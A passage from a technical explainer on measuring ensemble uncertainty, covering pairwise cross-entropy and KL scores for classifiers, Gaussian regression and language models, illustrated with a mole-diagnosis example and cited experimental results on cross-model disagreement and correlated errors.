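| 0.9 for half the moles, 0.6 for half | 67.0% | 0.499 | 0.063 |
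| 0.75 for all | 62.5% | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.95 for half, 0.55 for half | 70.5% | 0.443 | 0.119 |
| 1 for three-quarters, 0 for a quarter | 100% | 0 | 0.562 |

The first row shows the values that the classifiers' predictions imply. Ahdritz and colleagues call an ensemble *higher-order calibrated* if the spread of its members' predictions always matches the spread of the true distributions among the inputs that get those predictions. They prove that, for such an ensemble, the mean member entropy equals the average true entropy of those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to their mean.

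In the second row, the total is right only because two errors cancel. The mean member entropy is 0.499 nats, which is 0.063 below the outcomes' true entropy of 0.562. The pairwise KL divergence is 0.134, which is 0.063 above the members' actual extra loss of 0.071 compared with a forecaster who knows the true probability.

With two labels per input, a team can check whether the labels match each other as often as the members predict. The predicted rate is Σ_y p_i(y)² averaged over members, which for input C is (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 67%. Telling this from 62.5%, the rate under the averaged prediction, takes several hundred moles, each labelled twice. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per input are enough to check the split when squared error defines the entropy. With k labels, the error in approximating full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The pairwise KL divergence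 is harder to check than the squared-error split because it depends on the logarithms of small probabilities, and a handful of labels can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero.

Repeated labels also have to be independent draws of what the model predicts. A biopsy gives one result per mole, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover health outcomes of this kind. Two dermatologists can each give an opinion on the same photograph, but their agreement tests a model that predicts dermatologists' opinions, not biopsy results. If they trained at the same hospital, they may also make the same mistakes, which would make the moles look easier to classify than they are.

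In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that needs only one label per input. They observe that there is no common way to evaluate models' uncertainty because models express it in so many forms. They convert an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible distributions, measure the KL divergence from the label to the nearest distribution, and add a penalty for the size of the set, weighted by λ. Lower totals are better.

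For input C, the set contains every melanoma probability from 0.6 to 0.9. At a 75% melanoma rate, the average distance to the label is 0.308 and the size of the set is 0.208. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.75 has a distance of 0.562 and a size of zero. The ensemble that disagrees scores better if λ is below about 1.22 and worse if it is above. Whether disagreement improves the score therefore depends on the λ the user chooses. This comparison can help in choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the amount of disagreement was right.

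Synthetic data provide the most complete test because the true distribution is known at every input. A team can train an ensemble on such data and compare the members' mean entropy with the true entropy, and their pairwise KL divergence with their mean KL divergence from the true distribution. Generating new training sets also lets the team separate the effect of the data from the effect of the random seed.

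*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) applies two further tests to two-class models. The first checks whether the predicted probabilities approach one half and the uncertainty rises in the tails of the data distributions, where training examples are scarce. The second checks whether the average uncertainty over the test set falls, as it should, when the training set grows. Earlier work cited in the paper found that ensembles of neural networks failed the second test. Both tests check only the direction of a change, so an ensemble could pass them even if its uncertainty estimates were wrong by a factor of two.

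Because a clinic can't generate realistic moles with known probabilities, it can approximate them by treating its ensemble's averaged prediction as the truth. It draws new labels for its training photographs from that prediction, trains a new ensemble on them, and compares the new members' disagreement with their distance from the original prediction. If the disagreement is far smaller than that distance even in this test, it is probably wrong for real diagnoses too. A good result is weaker evidence, because real moles may differ in ways that the first ensemble never learned.

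## Applying the score to numerical predictions

The pairwise score also works when models predict a number instead of a class. Suppose the clinic wants to know how much a mole will widen over the next year. Each network in its ensemble outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a *Gaussian* (normal) distribution over the possible growth. The score is defined as before, except that probability densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

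### The cross entropy between two Gaussians

If member i supplies the outcomes and member j supplies the surprisals, then

CE(p_i, p_j) = ½ log(2πσ_j²) + σ_i²/(2σ_j²) + (μ_i − μ_j)²/(2σ_j²).

The logarithm increases with member j's spread, because a wide prediction has a low density even at its centre. The middle term compares the spread of the outcomes with the spread member j predicts. The last term is the squared distance between the means relative to member j's variance, so the same distance adds more to the score when member j's prediction is narrow. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii et al., 2025) derives the same formula but writes the two arguments in the opposite order.

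Suppose one member predicts a growth of 0 mm and another predicts 2 mm, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm.

- Each member's entropy is 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419.
- The cross entropy from either member to the other is 0.919 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.419.
- The score, averaged over all four pairs, is 2.419.
- The pairwise KL divergence is 2.419 − 1.419 = 1.

As with classes, there is a shortcut that avoids the pairs. If the averaged prediction has mean m and variance v, then

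score = (1/M) Σ_j [½ log(2πσ_j²) + (v + (m − μ_j)²)/(2σ_j²)].

Here m is 1 and v is 2, which gives 0.919 + 3/2 = 2.419 again.

Schweighofer and colleagues point out that most regression models do not learn a variance during training. If a team assigns the same fixed σ to every member, the average pairwise KL divergence is the variance of the members' means divided by σ², so it ranks inputs in the same order as that variance.

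### Why the total depends on the units

In centimetres, the same two predictions have means of 0 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1. The mean member entropy is now −0.884 and the score is 0.116, but the disagreement is still 1.

A density is a probability per unit of length. Each prediction's density at its centre is 0.40 per millimetre, or 3.99 per centimetre. A density above 1 has a negative surprisal, so *differential entropy*, the entropy of a density, can also be negative. A Gaussian's differential entropy is negative when σ is below 0.242 in the chosen unit. Switching to centimetres multiplies every density by ten, which subtracts log 10, or 2.303 nats, from every surprisal. A KL divergence compares two densities in the same unit, so the change cancels.

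Totals in nats are therefore not comparable between targets with different units, and a total of zero does not mean certainty. Expressing disagreement as a percentage of the total is also meaningless, because the same disagreement is 41% of the total in millimetres and about 860% in centimetres.

Changing the target's units shifts every input's score by the same amount, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Taking the logarithm of a positive target, such as a mole's diameter, shifts the scores of different inputs by different amounts, so it can change the ranking. The pairwise KL divergence stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of the target.

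A clinic can make the total independent of the unit by subtracting the logarithm of its measurement precision. For readings to the nearest 0.1 mm, the result is about 4.72 nats in either unit, which is approximately the pairwise score for the rounded readings.

### The variance split

Regression studies often use variances instead. The total variance of the averaged prediction is the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 mm². Gillis and Trappenberg describe the usual interpretation, in which the mean of the variances is aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means is epistemic. Neither part can be negative, and in the example each is half of the total whatever the unit.

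*Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that this split, for squared error, and the standard entropy split, for log loss, are two cases of one general law. Squared error also has a pairwise version, in which the disagreement is twice the variance of the means. In this example, the pairwise total is 3 mm², which is the expected squared error of a randomly chosen member's mean.

A third loss, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), measures the gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. It has the same unit as the target and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

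These measures behave very differently when one member reports a very small variance. In the table, the means stay at 0 and 2 mm and the first member's standard deviation stays at 1 mm.

| Second member's standard deviation | 1 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.01 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean member entropy | 1.419 | 0.268 | −0.884 |
| Pairwise KL divergence | 1.00 | 62.75 | 6,250 |
| **Pairwise cross entropy** | **2.42** | **63.02** | **6,249** |
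| Mean of the variances (mm²) | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Variance of the means (mm²) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Total variance (mm²)** | **2.000** | **1.505** | **1.500** |
| **Pairwise total under CRPS (mm)** | **1.05** | **1.01** | **1.01** |

Making a standard deviation ten times smaller here multiplies the disagreement by about a hundred, because Gaussian surprisal grows with the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. In the earlier example with classes, making a tiny probability ten times smaller added about 0.29 nats. At 0.1 mm, the first member's mean is 20 standard deviations away from the second's. If the first member is right, the second member's expected log loss is 248.6 nats. But no realistic dataset has enough data to show what happens 20 standard deviations from a mean, so most of that figure comes from assuming a Gaussian shape.

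The total variance falls as the second member becomes more confident, even though the contradiction gets worse. The variance of the means also misses disagreement about the spread. If both members predict 0 mm, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 mm, the variance of the means is zero, while the pairwise KL divergence is 12.25.

Training can produce such small variances. In a small experiment on noisy data around a sine curve, Fishkov and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance collapsed away from the training data. The variance stayed fairly constant when the network instead output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), from which μ and σ can be calculated. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related problem in which training with Gaussian log loss neglects regions that the network fits poorly. Setting a minimum standard deviation is a simple safeguard. A minimum of 0.5 mm would reduce the disagreement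 of 62.75 to 2.78, so the choice of minimum matters as much as the choice of clipping level does for class predictions.

### The entropy of the averaged prediction

For numerical predictions, the pairwise score is easier to compute than the measure it was meant to replace. It needs only the logarithms of single Gaussian densities, which are quadratics, so their expectations depend only on means and variances. The earlier measure requires the entropy of a *mixture*, the average of several Gaussian densities. The logarithm of a mixture contains a sum of exponentials and does not simplify, so this entropy has no known closed form.

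With one output, numerical integration is practical. In the example, it gives an entropy of 1.756 for the averaged prediction and a mutual information of 0.337. With many outputs, the usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws outcomes from the mixture and averages their surprisals.

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, offer an alternative that needs no samples:

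estimate = mean member entropy − (1/M) Σ_i log[(1/M) Σ_j exp(−D(p_i, p_j))].

D measures the distance between two predictions. The exponential is 1 for identical predictions and close to 0 for distant ones, so the average inside the logarithm is roughly the share of members whose predictions are close to member i's. The estimate equals the mean member entropy when all predictions are identical, and is higher by log M when they are all far apart, because each prediction is then close only to itself.

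Kolchinsky and Tracey prove that using the KL divergence for D gives an upper bound on the mixture's entropy. Using the *Bhattacharyya distance*, −log ∫ √(p_i(y) p_j(y)) dy, gives a lower bound. In the example, the distances between the two members are 2 and 0.5, which lead to these values:

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Mean member entropy | 1.419 |
| Bhattacharyya lower bound | 1.638 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1.756 |
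| KL upper bound | 1.985 |
| Pairwise cross entropy | 2.419 |

The pairwise score is also an upper bound on the mutual information, but it is looser than the KL bound because it averages the distances directly, and they can grow without limit. When the second member's standard deviation is 0.1 mm, the KL bound on the mutual information is 0.682, while the pairwise KL divergence is 62.75. The upper and lower bounds meet when the members form tight, well-separated clusters.

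### Choosing training data with the bounds

Berry and Meger (2023) used both bounds for active learning in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*. They subtracted the mean member entropy from each bound to estimate the mutual information, and added the inputs with the highest estimates to the training set. The work later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models with Pairwise Epistemic Estimators* (2025).

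Berry and Meger's main ensembles had five members built from *normalizing flows*, networks that use an invertible transformation to reshape a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. The members shared this transformation, which leaves mutual information unchanged, so it was enough to compare the underlying Gaussians.

The ensembles learned to predict the next state of simulated moving bodies. Training began with 200 examples, and each of 100 rounds added ten more. The table shows the final root mean squared error on test data, averaged over ten runs.

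| Task | Outputs | Random choice | Monte Carlo | KL bound | Bhattacharyya bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Ant | 32 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Humanoid | 257 | 6.59 | 10.71 | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The Humanoid result does not isolate the quality of the estimates, because the bounds were used to select from 10,000 candidates per round and Monte Carlo from only 100. Scoring more with Monte Carlo would have taken too much computation. Pool size does not fully explain the result, since four other active-learning methods also had 10,000 candidates and finished with errors of about 11, worse than random choice. On Hopper, Monte Carlo matched the bounds once it had enough samples per input.

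Berry and Meger report that the bounds are roughly 10 to 100 times faster to compute than Monte Carlo estimates. They used five members and, for the flows, 1,000 Monte Carlo samples per input. Five members require 20 KL divergences or 10 Bhattacharyya distances. The number grows with the square of the ensemble's size, so 100 members would require 9,900 KL divergences, and the advantage would shrink. The comparison covers only estimates of mutual information. The pairwise KL divergence needs no sampling, and the shortcut computes it without comparing pairs.

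The bounds are biased, but Berry and Meger consider this harmless for active learning because only the order of the inputs matters. Their one-dimensional tests support this, but the bounds aren't guaranteed to preserve the order. Suppose that at one input both ensemble members predict a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. At another, both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 2.3 apart. The KL bound on the mutual information is 0.617 at the first input and 0.625 at the second, while the Bhattacharyya bound is 0.325 at the first and 0.277 at the second. The two bounds rank the inputs in opposite orders, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

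### Comparing losses on regression tasks

Fishkov and colleagues compared measures based on log loss, squared error, CRPS and a quadratic loss. They first altered an ensemble's beliefs directly, starting with means spread evenly from −1 to 1 and variances from 1 to 2. Moving all the means by the same amount changed none of the measures. Doubling the range of the means raised both the pairwise totals and the disagreement.

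Fishkov and colleagues thought that raising the variances to between 2 and 3 should increase every measure, but most disagreement measures fell. The pairwise KL divergence, for example, fell from 0.251 to 0.142. This is reasonable under log loss, because the same distance between means adds less loss when the outcomes are noisier.

Next, they trained ten networks on 1,200 points drawn from two overlapping curves. Disagreement rose outside the range of the training data, and the entropy of the individual networks' predictions was highest where a point was about equally likely to come from either curve.

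They then tested ensembles of ten networks on image tasks. For selective prediction, the networks counted dots, measured the angles of arrows, or counted the pixels that belonged to roads, cars and other classes in street scenes. The researchers measured how closely ranking by the score matched ranking by the actual squared error. To test the detection of unfamiliar inputs, they had the networks read four-digit numbers made from images of handwritten digits, and replaced some or all of the digits with other images. A separate active-learning test used six tables of numerical data. In the table, lower values are better in the first and third columns of results.

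| Measure | Selective prediction | Unfamiliar inputs (AUROC) | Active learning (average rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross entropy | 0.323 | 0.802 | 15.7 |
| Pairwise KL divergence | 0.397 | 0.827 | 13.9 |
| Mean member entropy | 0.356 | 0.713 | 19.1 |
| Squared error, pairwise total | 0.320 | 0.792 | 16.9 |
| Squared error, pairwise disagreement | 0.325 | 0.820 | 17.5 |
| CRPS, pairwise total | 0.318 | 0.794 | 16.6 |
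| CRPS, pairwise disagreement | 0.339 | 0.825 | 17.2 |
| Random choice | – | – | 20.5 |

For selective prediction, Fishkov and colleagues recommend the pairwise total. The choice of loss hardly matters, because the three totals differed by at most 0.005 and each varied by about 0.007. The pairwise KL divergence did much worse, especially at counting road pixels, where it scored 0.479 against 0.215 for the pairwise cross entropy. This is probably because it divides by the members' variances, so it is high when confident members differ slightly, even if the squared error is small.

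Unlike in most of the classification tests, disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs better than the totals did. It worked better when the altered part of the image had more effect on the answer. The pairwise KL divergence reached an AUROC of 0.922 when a letter replaced the thousands digit, but only 0.581 when a letter replaced the units digit.

In the active-learning test, the pairwise KL divergence had the best average rank of the measures in the table, but the ranks varied widely. Fishkov and colleagues selected examples at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For scores in nats, changing the units of the predicted quantity doesn't affect these probabilities, because it adds the same constant to every total. For variances and CRPS, it does affect them, so a team using those measures has to choose a scale first.

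Of the measures in the table, the pairwise KL divergence did best in two of the tests and worst in selective prediction. This fits a result from Paplhám and colleagues, who found that on datasets with repeated human labels, the ranking of uncertainty methods differs between selective prediction, active learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### Predictions made of many numbers

Some models predict thousands of numbers at once. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, such as those of air flow around a car. These simulations give the same result every time, so any variance left after training reflects the network's errors rather than chance.

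If each ensemble member treats its outputs as independent, the KL divergence between two members is the sum of their divergences on each output. A disagreement of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 points on a car's surface adds up to 10 nats, even if it all comes from one small difference in overall air pressure.

An engineer usually needs a single quantity, such as drag. Tangsali and colleagues warn that combining the standard deviations at separate points does not generally give the uncertainty of such a quantity, because the errors at those points depend on each other. For example, two members can disagree about the pressure at every point on a flat panel and still predict the same total force, if one predicts higher pressure on half of the panel and equally lower pressure on the other half. If it predicted higher pressure everywhere by that same amount, the total forces would differ. Computing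 the drag from each member's complete prediction and then comparing the results avoids this problem.

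## Applying the score to language models

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so each step is a classification problem with thousands of classes. The pairwise score has a token-level version, which compares the models' predictions for the next token at one position in a fixed text, and an answer-level version, which compares the probabilities they give to complete answers.

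### From tokens to answers

The score applies unchanged to individual tokens. Each model reads the same *prefix*, the text up to some position, and the shortcut formula gives a score for the next token.

At the answer level, let P_i(y) be the probability that model i writes the complete answer y. This is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to a chain rule:

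CE(P_i, P_j) = Σ_t E[CE(p_i(· | y_<t), p_j(· | y_<t))].

Here p_i(· | y_<t) is model i's prediction for token t after the prefix y_<t, and E averages over the prefixes that model i generates.

Suppose two language models report on the clinic's mole in two tokens, a diagnosis and a recommendation. As in input C, the confident model gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.9 and the cautious one gives it 0.6. After "melanoma", both always write "biopsy". After "harmless", the confident model gives "discharge" and "recheck" equal probability, while the cautious one gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

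- When the confident model writes and the cautious one scores, the cross entropy is 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.64.
- When the cautious model writes and the confident one scores, it is 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 1.26.

The recommendation adds more to the score in the second case mainly because the cautious model writes "harmless" four times as often. With self-pairs included, the score is 0.79 for complete answers and 0.63 for the diagnosis alone.

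The sum of the token-level scores along one fixed text does not give the answer-level score, because it covers only the prefixes in that text. For the report "melanoma biopsy", the second token scores zero, and the sum leaves out the models' disagreement about harmless moles.

### Estimating the score from samples

No computer can add up all the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. But cross entropy is an average, so we can estimate it from a sample:

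1. Draw an answer from model i, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Have model j read the answer, and add up the surprisals of its tokens under model j.
3. Repeat with new answers and average the totals.

The result is an unbiased estimate of CE(P_i, P_j). For example, if the cautious model generates "harmless recheck", the confident model assigns that answer a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so this draw contributes −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 nats.

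One can estimate the full pairwise score from a single answer by drawing it from a randomly chosen member and averaging its surprisal over all members. This applies the earlier shortcut to complete answers. Leaving the member that wrote the answer out of the average gives the score without self-pairs. Either estimate can be noisy because a small sample may miss a rare answer with a huge surprisal.

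Malinin and Gales wanted to measure disagreement at no extra cost while an ensemble was already producing translations or transcripts. Such an ensemble usually writes each answer jointly, from an averaged prediction. Mutual information and the pairwise KL divergence both require answers that the members write separately. Averaging their token-level values along the joint answers is cheaper, but the prefixes then come from the wrong distribution, so the result does not approach the answer-level value even with unlimited samples. Reverse mutual information avoids the problem because its outcomes come from the averaged prediction:

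estimate = mean over joint answers y of [log P̄(y) − (1/M) Σ_j log P_j(y)].

The averaged probability P̄(y) can be computed in two ways. Bayesian model averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities for the complete answer. To generate text this way, the ensemble has to give more weight at each step to the members that predicted the prefix well. Malinin and Gales used software that instead averages the next-token probabilities with equal weights at every step. This repeats the mistake of treating two presses of the red and green machine as independent, yet it worked slightly better. On clean speech, the word error rate was 4.2% with token-by-token averaging and 4.5% with whole-answer averaging. On harder recordings, the rates were 11.3% and 12.6%, respectively. Malinin and Gales suspect that averaging by token suits a decoder that also makes its decisions token by token.

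The entropy of "the averaged model" therefore depends on which average the team uses. The sampling estimate of the pairwise score does not depend on this choice, because it needs only the log probabilities of individual members.

#### Translation and speech

Malinin and Gales tested the measures on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognisers. They generated answers with beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial answers at each step, and weighted each answer by its probability, so their estimates are approximations rather than averages over random draws.

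Measures of total uncertainty were best at finding bad outputs. Using the surprisal of the tokens the ensemble wrote, instead of the entropy at each position, also helped. For English-to-German translation, this raised the score from 28 to 46, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect. Entropy includes the probabilities of all the words the ensemble could have written, and in translation many of those would have been equally good.

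The result was different when the English-to-German models received French sentences. The models confidently copied the French into their output, so total uncertainty was lower for French than for ordinary English input. Total uncertainty therefore had an AUROC of only 0.22 or 0.27 for detecting the French, depending on the estimator, which is much worse than guessing. Mutual information reached 0.65, the pairwise KL divergence 0.71, and reverse mutual information 0.75 or 0.80. These measures did better because the members, though all confident, still assigned different probabilities to the output.

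### Probabilities, tokens and length

Both versions of the score need the models' token probabilities. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* that these are often unavailable for closed models. A team that can get only text has to compare the text of the models' answers instead.

The token-level version also needs a shared vocabulary, because otherwise the models' predictions cover different classes. Networks trained from different starting weights have one, but models from different companies usually don't. The answer-level version doesn't need one, because model j can split the written answer into its own tokens and multiply their probabilities. The product slightly understates the probability of the text if the model could also have produced it from a different split.

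The third requirement is a rule for answer length. Total surprisal grows with every token, so long answers tend to look uncertain. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this but can hide a single wrong word in a long answer. If verifiers split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, their per-token scores are also hard to compare, and surprisal per word or per character is fairer.

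Dividing each answer's surprisal by its own length can make the measured disagreement negative, which it should never be. Suppose model i gives probabilities of 0.5 to a one-token answer and 0.5 to a ten-token answer, while model j gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence from i to j is 0.020, but if we divide each answer's contribution by its length before averaging, the result is −0.080. Dividing the average total surprisal by the average length avoids this problem.

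### Cross-model perplexity

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a simpler relative of the score that needs one answer and one extra model. A *generator* writes the answer and a *verifier* reads it. If the answer has T tokens y_1 to y_T, and p_v is the verifier's prediction, then

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_v(y_t | prompt, y_<t)).

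Suppose the verifier gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02. Their surprisals are 0.223, 0.693 and 3.912, which average 1.609, so the perplexity is e^1.609 = 5. Most of the total surprisal comes from the third token. If the answer continued with seven more tokens that each had a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would fall to 1.6, even though the third token's probability would still be 0.02.

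The logarithm of this perplexity is a one-sided, length-normalised quantity related to cross entropy. It is a biased estimate of the cross entropy because the generator decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. If the cautious classifier from input C generated the diagnosis this way, it would always write "melanoma", and the confident classifier's surprisal would always be 0.105, while the cross entropy is 0.984. This bias matters less than it seems, because a user wants to know whether the answer they received is right, not how surprising the generator's answers would be on average.

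Gorbett and Jana also test *cross-model entropy*, the mean entropy of the verifier's predictions at the same positions. Despite its name, it is not a cross entropy, because it uses the generator's text but not the generator's probabilities.

#### When a second model helps

The experiments used seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and up to 2,000 questions per dataset. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. TriviaQA has trivia questions, with or without a passage to read. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the generator's wrong answers, averaged over 14 or 15 pairs of models.

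| Dataset | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity works best on MMLU, where an answer is a single token and wording doesn't matter. With Qwen-7B verifying OLMo-7B's answers there, cross-model perplexity scored 0.896, while OLMo-7B's own entropy scored 0.503, no better than guessing. The generator's entropy does well on trivia because a model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over several answers.

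For some pairs of models on trivia questions, cross-model perplexity did worse than the answering model's own entropy. When Qwen-7B verified Mistral-7B's answers to questions that came with a passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, against 0.85 for Mistral's entropy. Gorbett and Jana explain that the two models were almost equally accurate and probably shared gaps in their knowledge. That would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but it doesn't explain a value below 0.5. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers was even lower, at 0.30, so the form of the answers may be part of the problem.

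In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator, so the results don't show how well a weaker model can check a stronger one. A larger gap in accuracy made no clear difference on MMLU but helped on TriviaQA.

A more compute-intensive check has the verifier write its own answer and tests whether the two answers match. Among pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, this raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.623 to 0.898. Different solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same number, and every unfamiliar step raises perplexity. On MMLU, matching answers gave an AUROC of 0.756 and perplexity gave 0.749. Matching should need no extra computation on MMLU, because the verifier's prediction for the single answer token already shows which option it would choose.

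### Different words for the same answer

Suppose a verifier answers a history question with "It was 1941" 90% of the time and "1941" 10% of the time. If the generator writes "1941", the verifier's surprisal is 2.30 nats, even though both models give the same year. An answer-level cross entropy counts this as uncertainty because it treats every wording as a separate outcome. Comparing the meanings of the answers instead avoids this problem.

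#### Similarity between and within models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with generated text alone. They draw several answers from the model under test and from other models of similar size. A function s(a, b) measures how similar two answers are in meaning. Their three quantities are:

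- own variability = 1 − the mean similarity between two answers from the tested model
- total = 1 − the mean similarity between its answers and the other models' answers
- disagreement = total − own variability.

If s is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the total is the probability that two answers drawn from different models differ in meaning. This total replaces the surprisal −log p in the pairwise score with 1 − p, so it never exceeds 1.

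At input C, two diagnoses from the confident model conflict 18% of the time, and a diagnosis from the confident model conflicts with one from the cautious model 42% of the time, so the disagreement is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24. When the cautious model is under test, the total is still 0.42 but that model's own variability is 0.48, so the disagreement is −0.06. Unlike a KL divergence, this measure can be negative. The average over both directions is 0.09, which is half the squared distance between the two predictions and therefore cannot be negative.

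Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. A larger model judged which answers were correct. They computed both scores from ten answers, using two from each of the five models for the total and ten from a single model for its own variability. On average, the total had a higher AUROC on every task. The gains were largest for questions that combine facts from several documents (0.15), questions in a conversation (0.14) and German-to-English translation (0.13). Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, disagreement with other models was noticeably higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

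They also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Disagreement was least informative for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising a news article, where two good summaries can differ greatly in meaning. It was also often weak on its own and, as in most of the image tests, more useful as part of a total. When the models answered trivia questions in order of certainty, the running error rate averaged 0.34 using disagreement, 0.25 using the model's own variability and 0.21 using the total of the two.

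#### Programs that behave alike

Programs have a more objective test of meaning, because a computer can run them. Wei and colleagues put two programs in the same group if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs. If model i writes programs in group g with probability p_i(g), and p̄(g) is the average over M models, then their *ensemble semantic entropy* is

−Σ_g p̄(g) log p̄(g) = mean member entropy + Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members.

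For M models weighted equally, this divergence is the mutual information. The measure is therefore the entropy of the averaged prediction, where the classes are kinds of behaviour. The pairwise cross entropy of the same groups would often be infinite because, with only six programs from each model, any behaviour that one model does not produce gets an estimated probability of zero.

Wei and colleagues examined easy programming problems on which at least three of six attempts failed. GLM4-9B produced the same wrong behaviour in at least five of six programs on 31% of these problems, and Qwen3-8B did so on 49%. When three programs came from each model, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 6% of the problems. Many errors that were consistent within one model therefore showed up as disagreement when the two were combined.

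They then measured the correlation between uncertainty and the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A strongly negative correlation is best. Each row uses 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or half from each of two models.

| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
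| Qwen3-Coder-485B | gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the first model. Compared with the better model in each pair, only the second pair gained much, and the pair with the largest models gained nothing. The comparison is also imperfect because a pair's programs differ from those of either model alone, so each column is about predicting the success of a different set of programs.

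The pairs looked better in a test where the system could decline to answer. When the system could accept at most 5% of the problems it would get wrong, Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of those it would get right, and adding GLM4-9B raised this to 72%. Grouping programs by behaviour mattered at least as much as adding a model. The correlation between the entropy of the raw text and success ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 across models, so for some models the entropy was higher when the programs were better.

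### How often models share errors

All these methods miss errors that the second model would also make. In one of Gorbett and Jana's tests on MMLU, average cross-model perplexity was nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both models were wrong. A second model therefore helps less the more often it makes the same errors as the generator.

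Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a pair of models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so using better models won't necessarily reduce this overlap. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

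Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. A small follow-up compared newer GPT and Claude models. The GPT models and the two smaller of the three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

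#### Accuracy or independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of independence. Suppose two models judge whether false claims are true, and wrongly accept them with probabilities e₁ and e₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

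If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A somewhat more accurate verifier can therefore help more than a more independent one.

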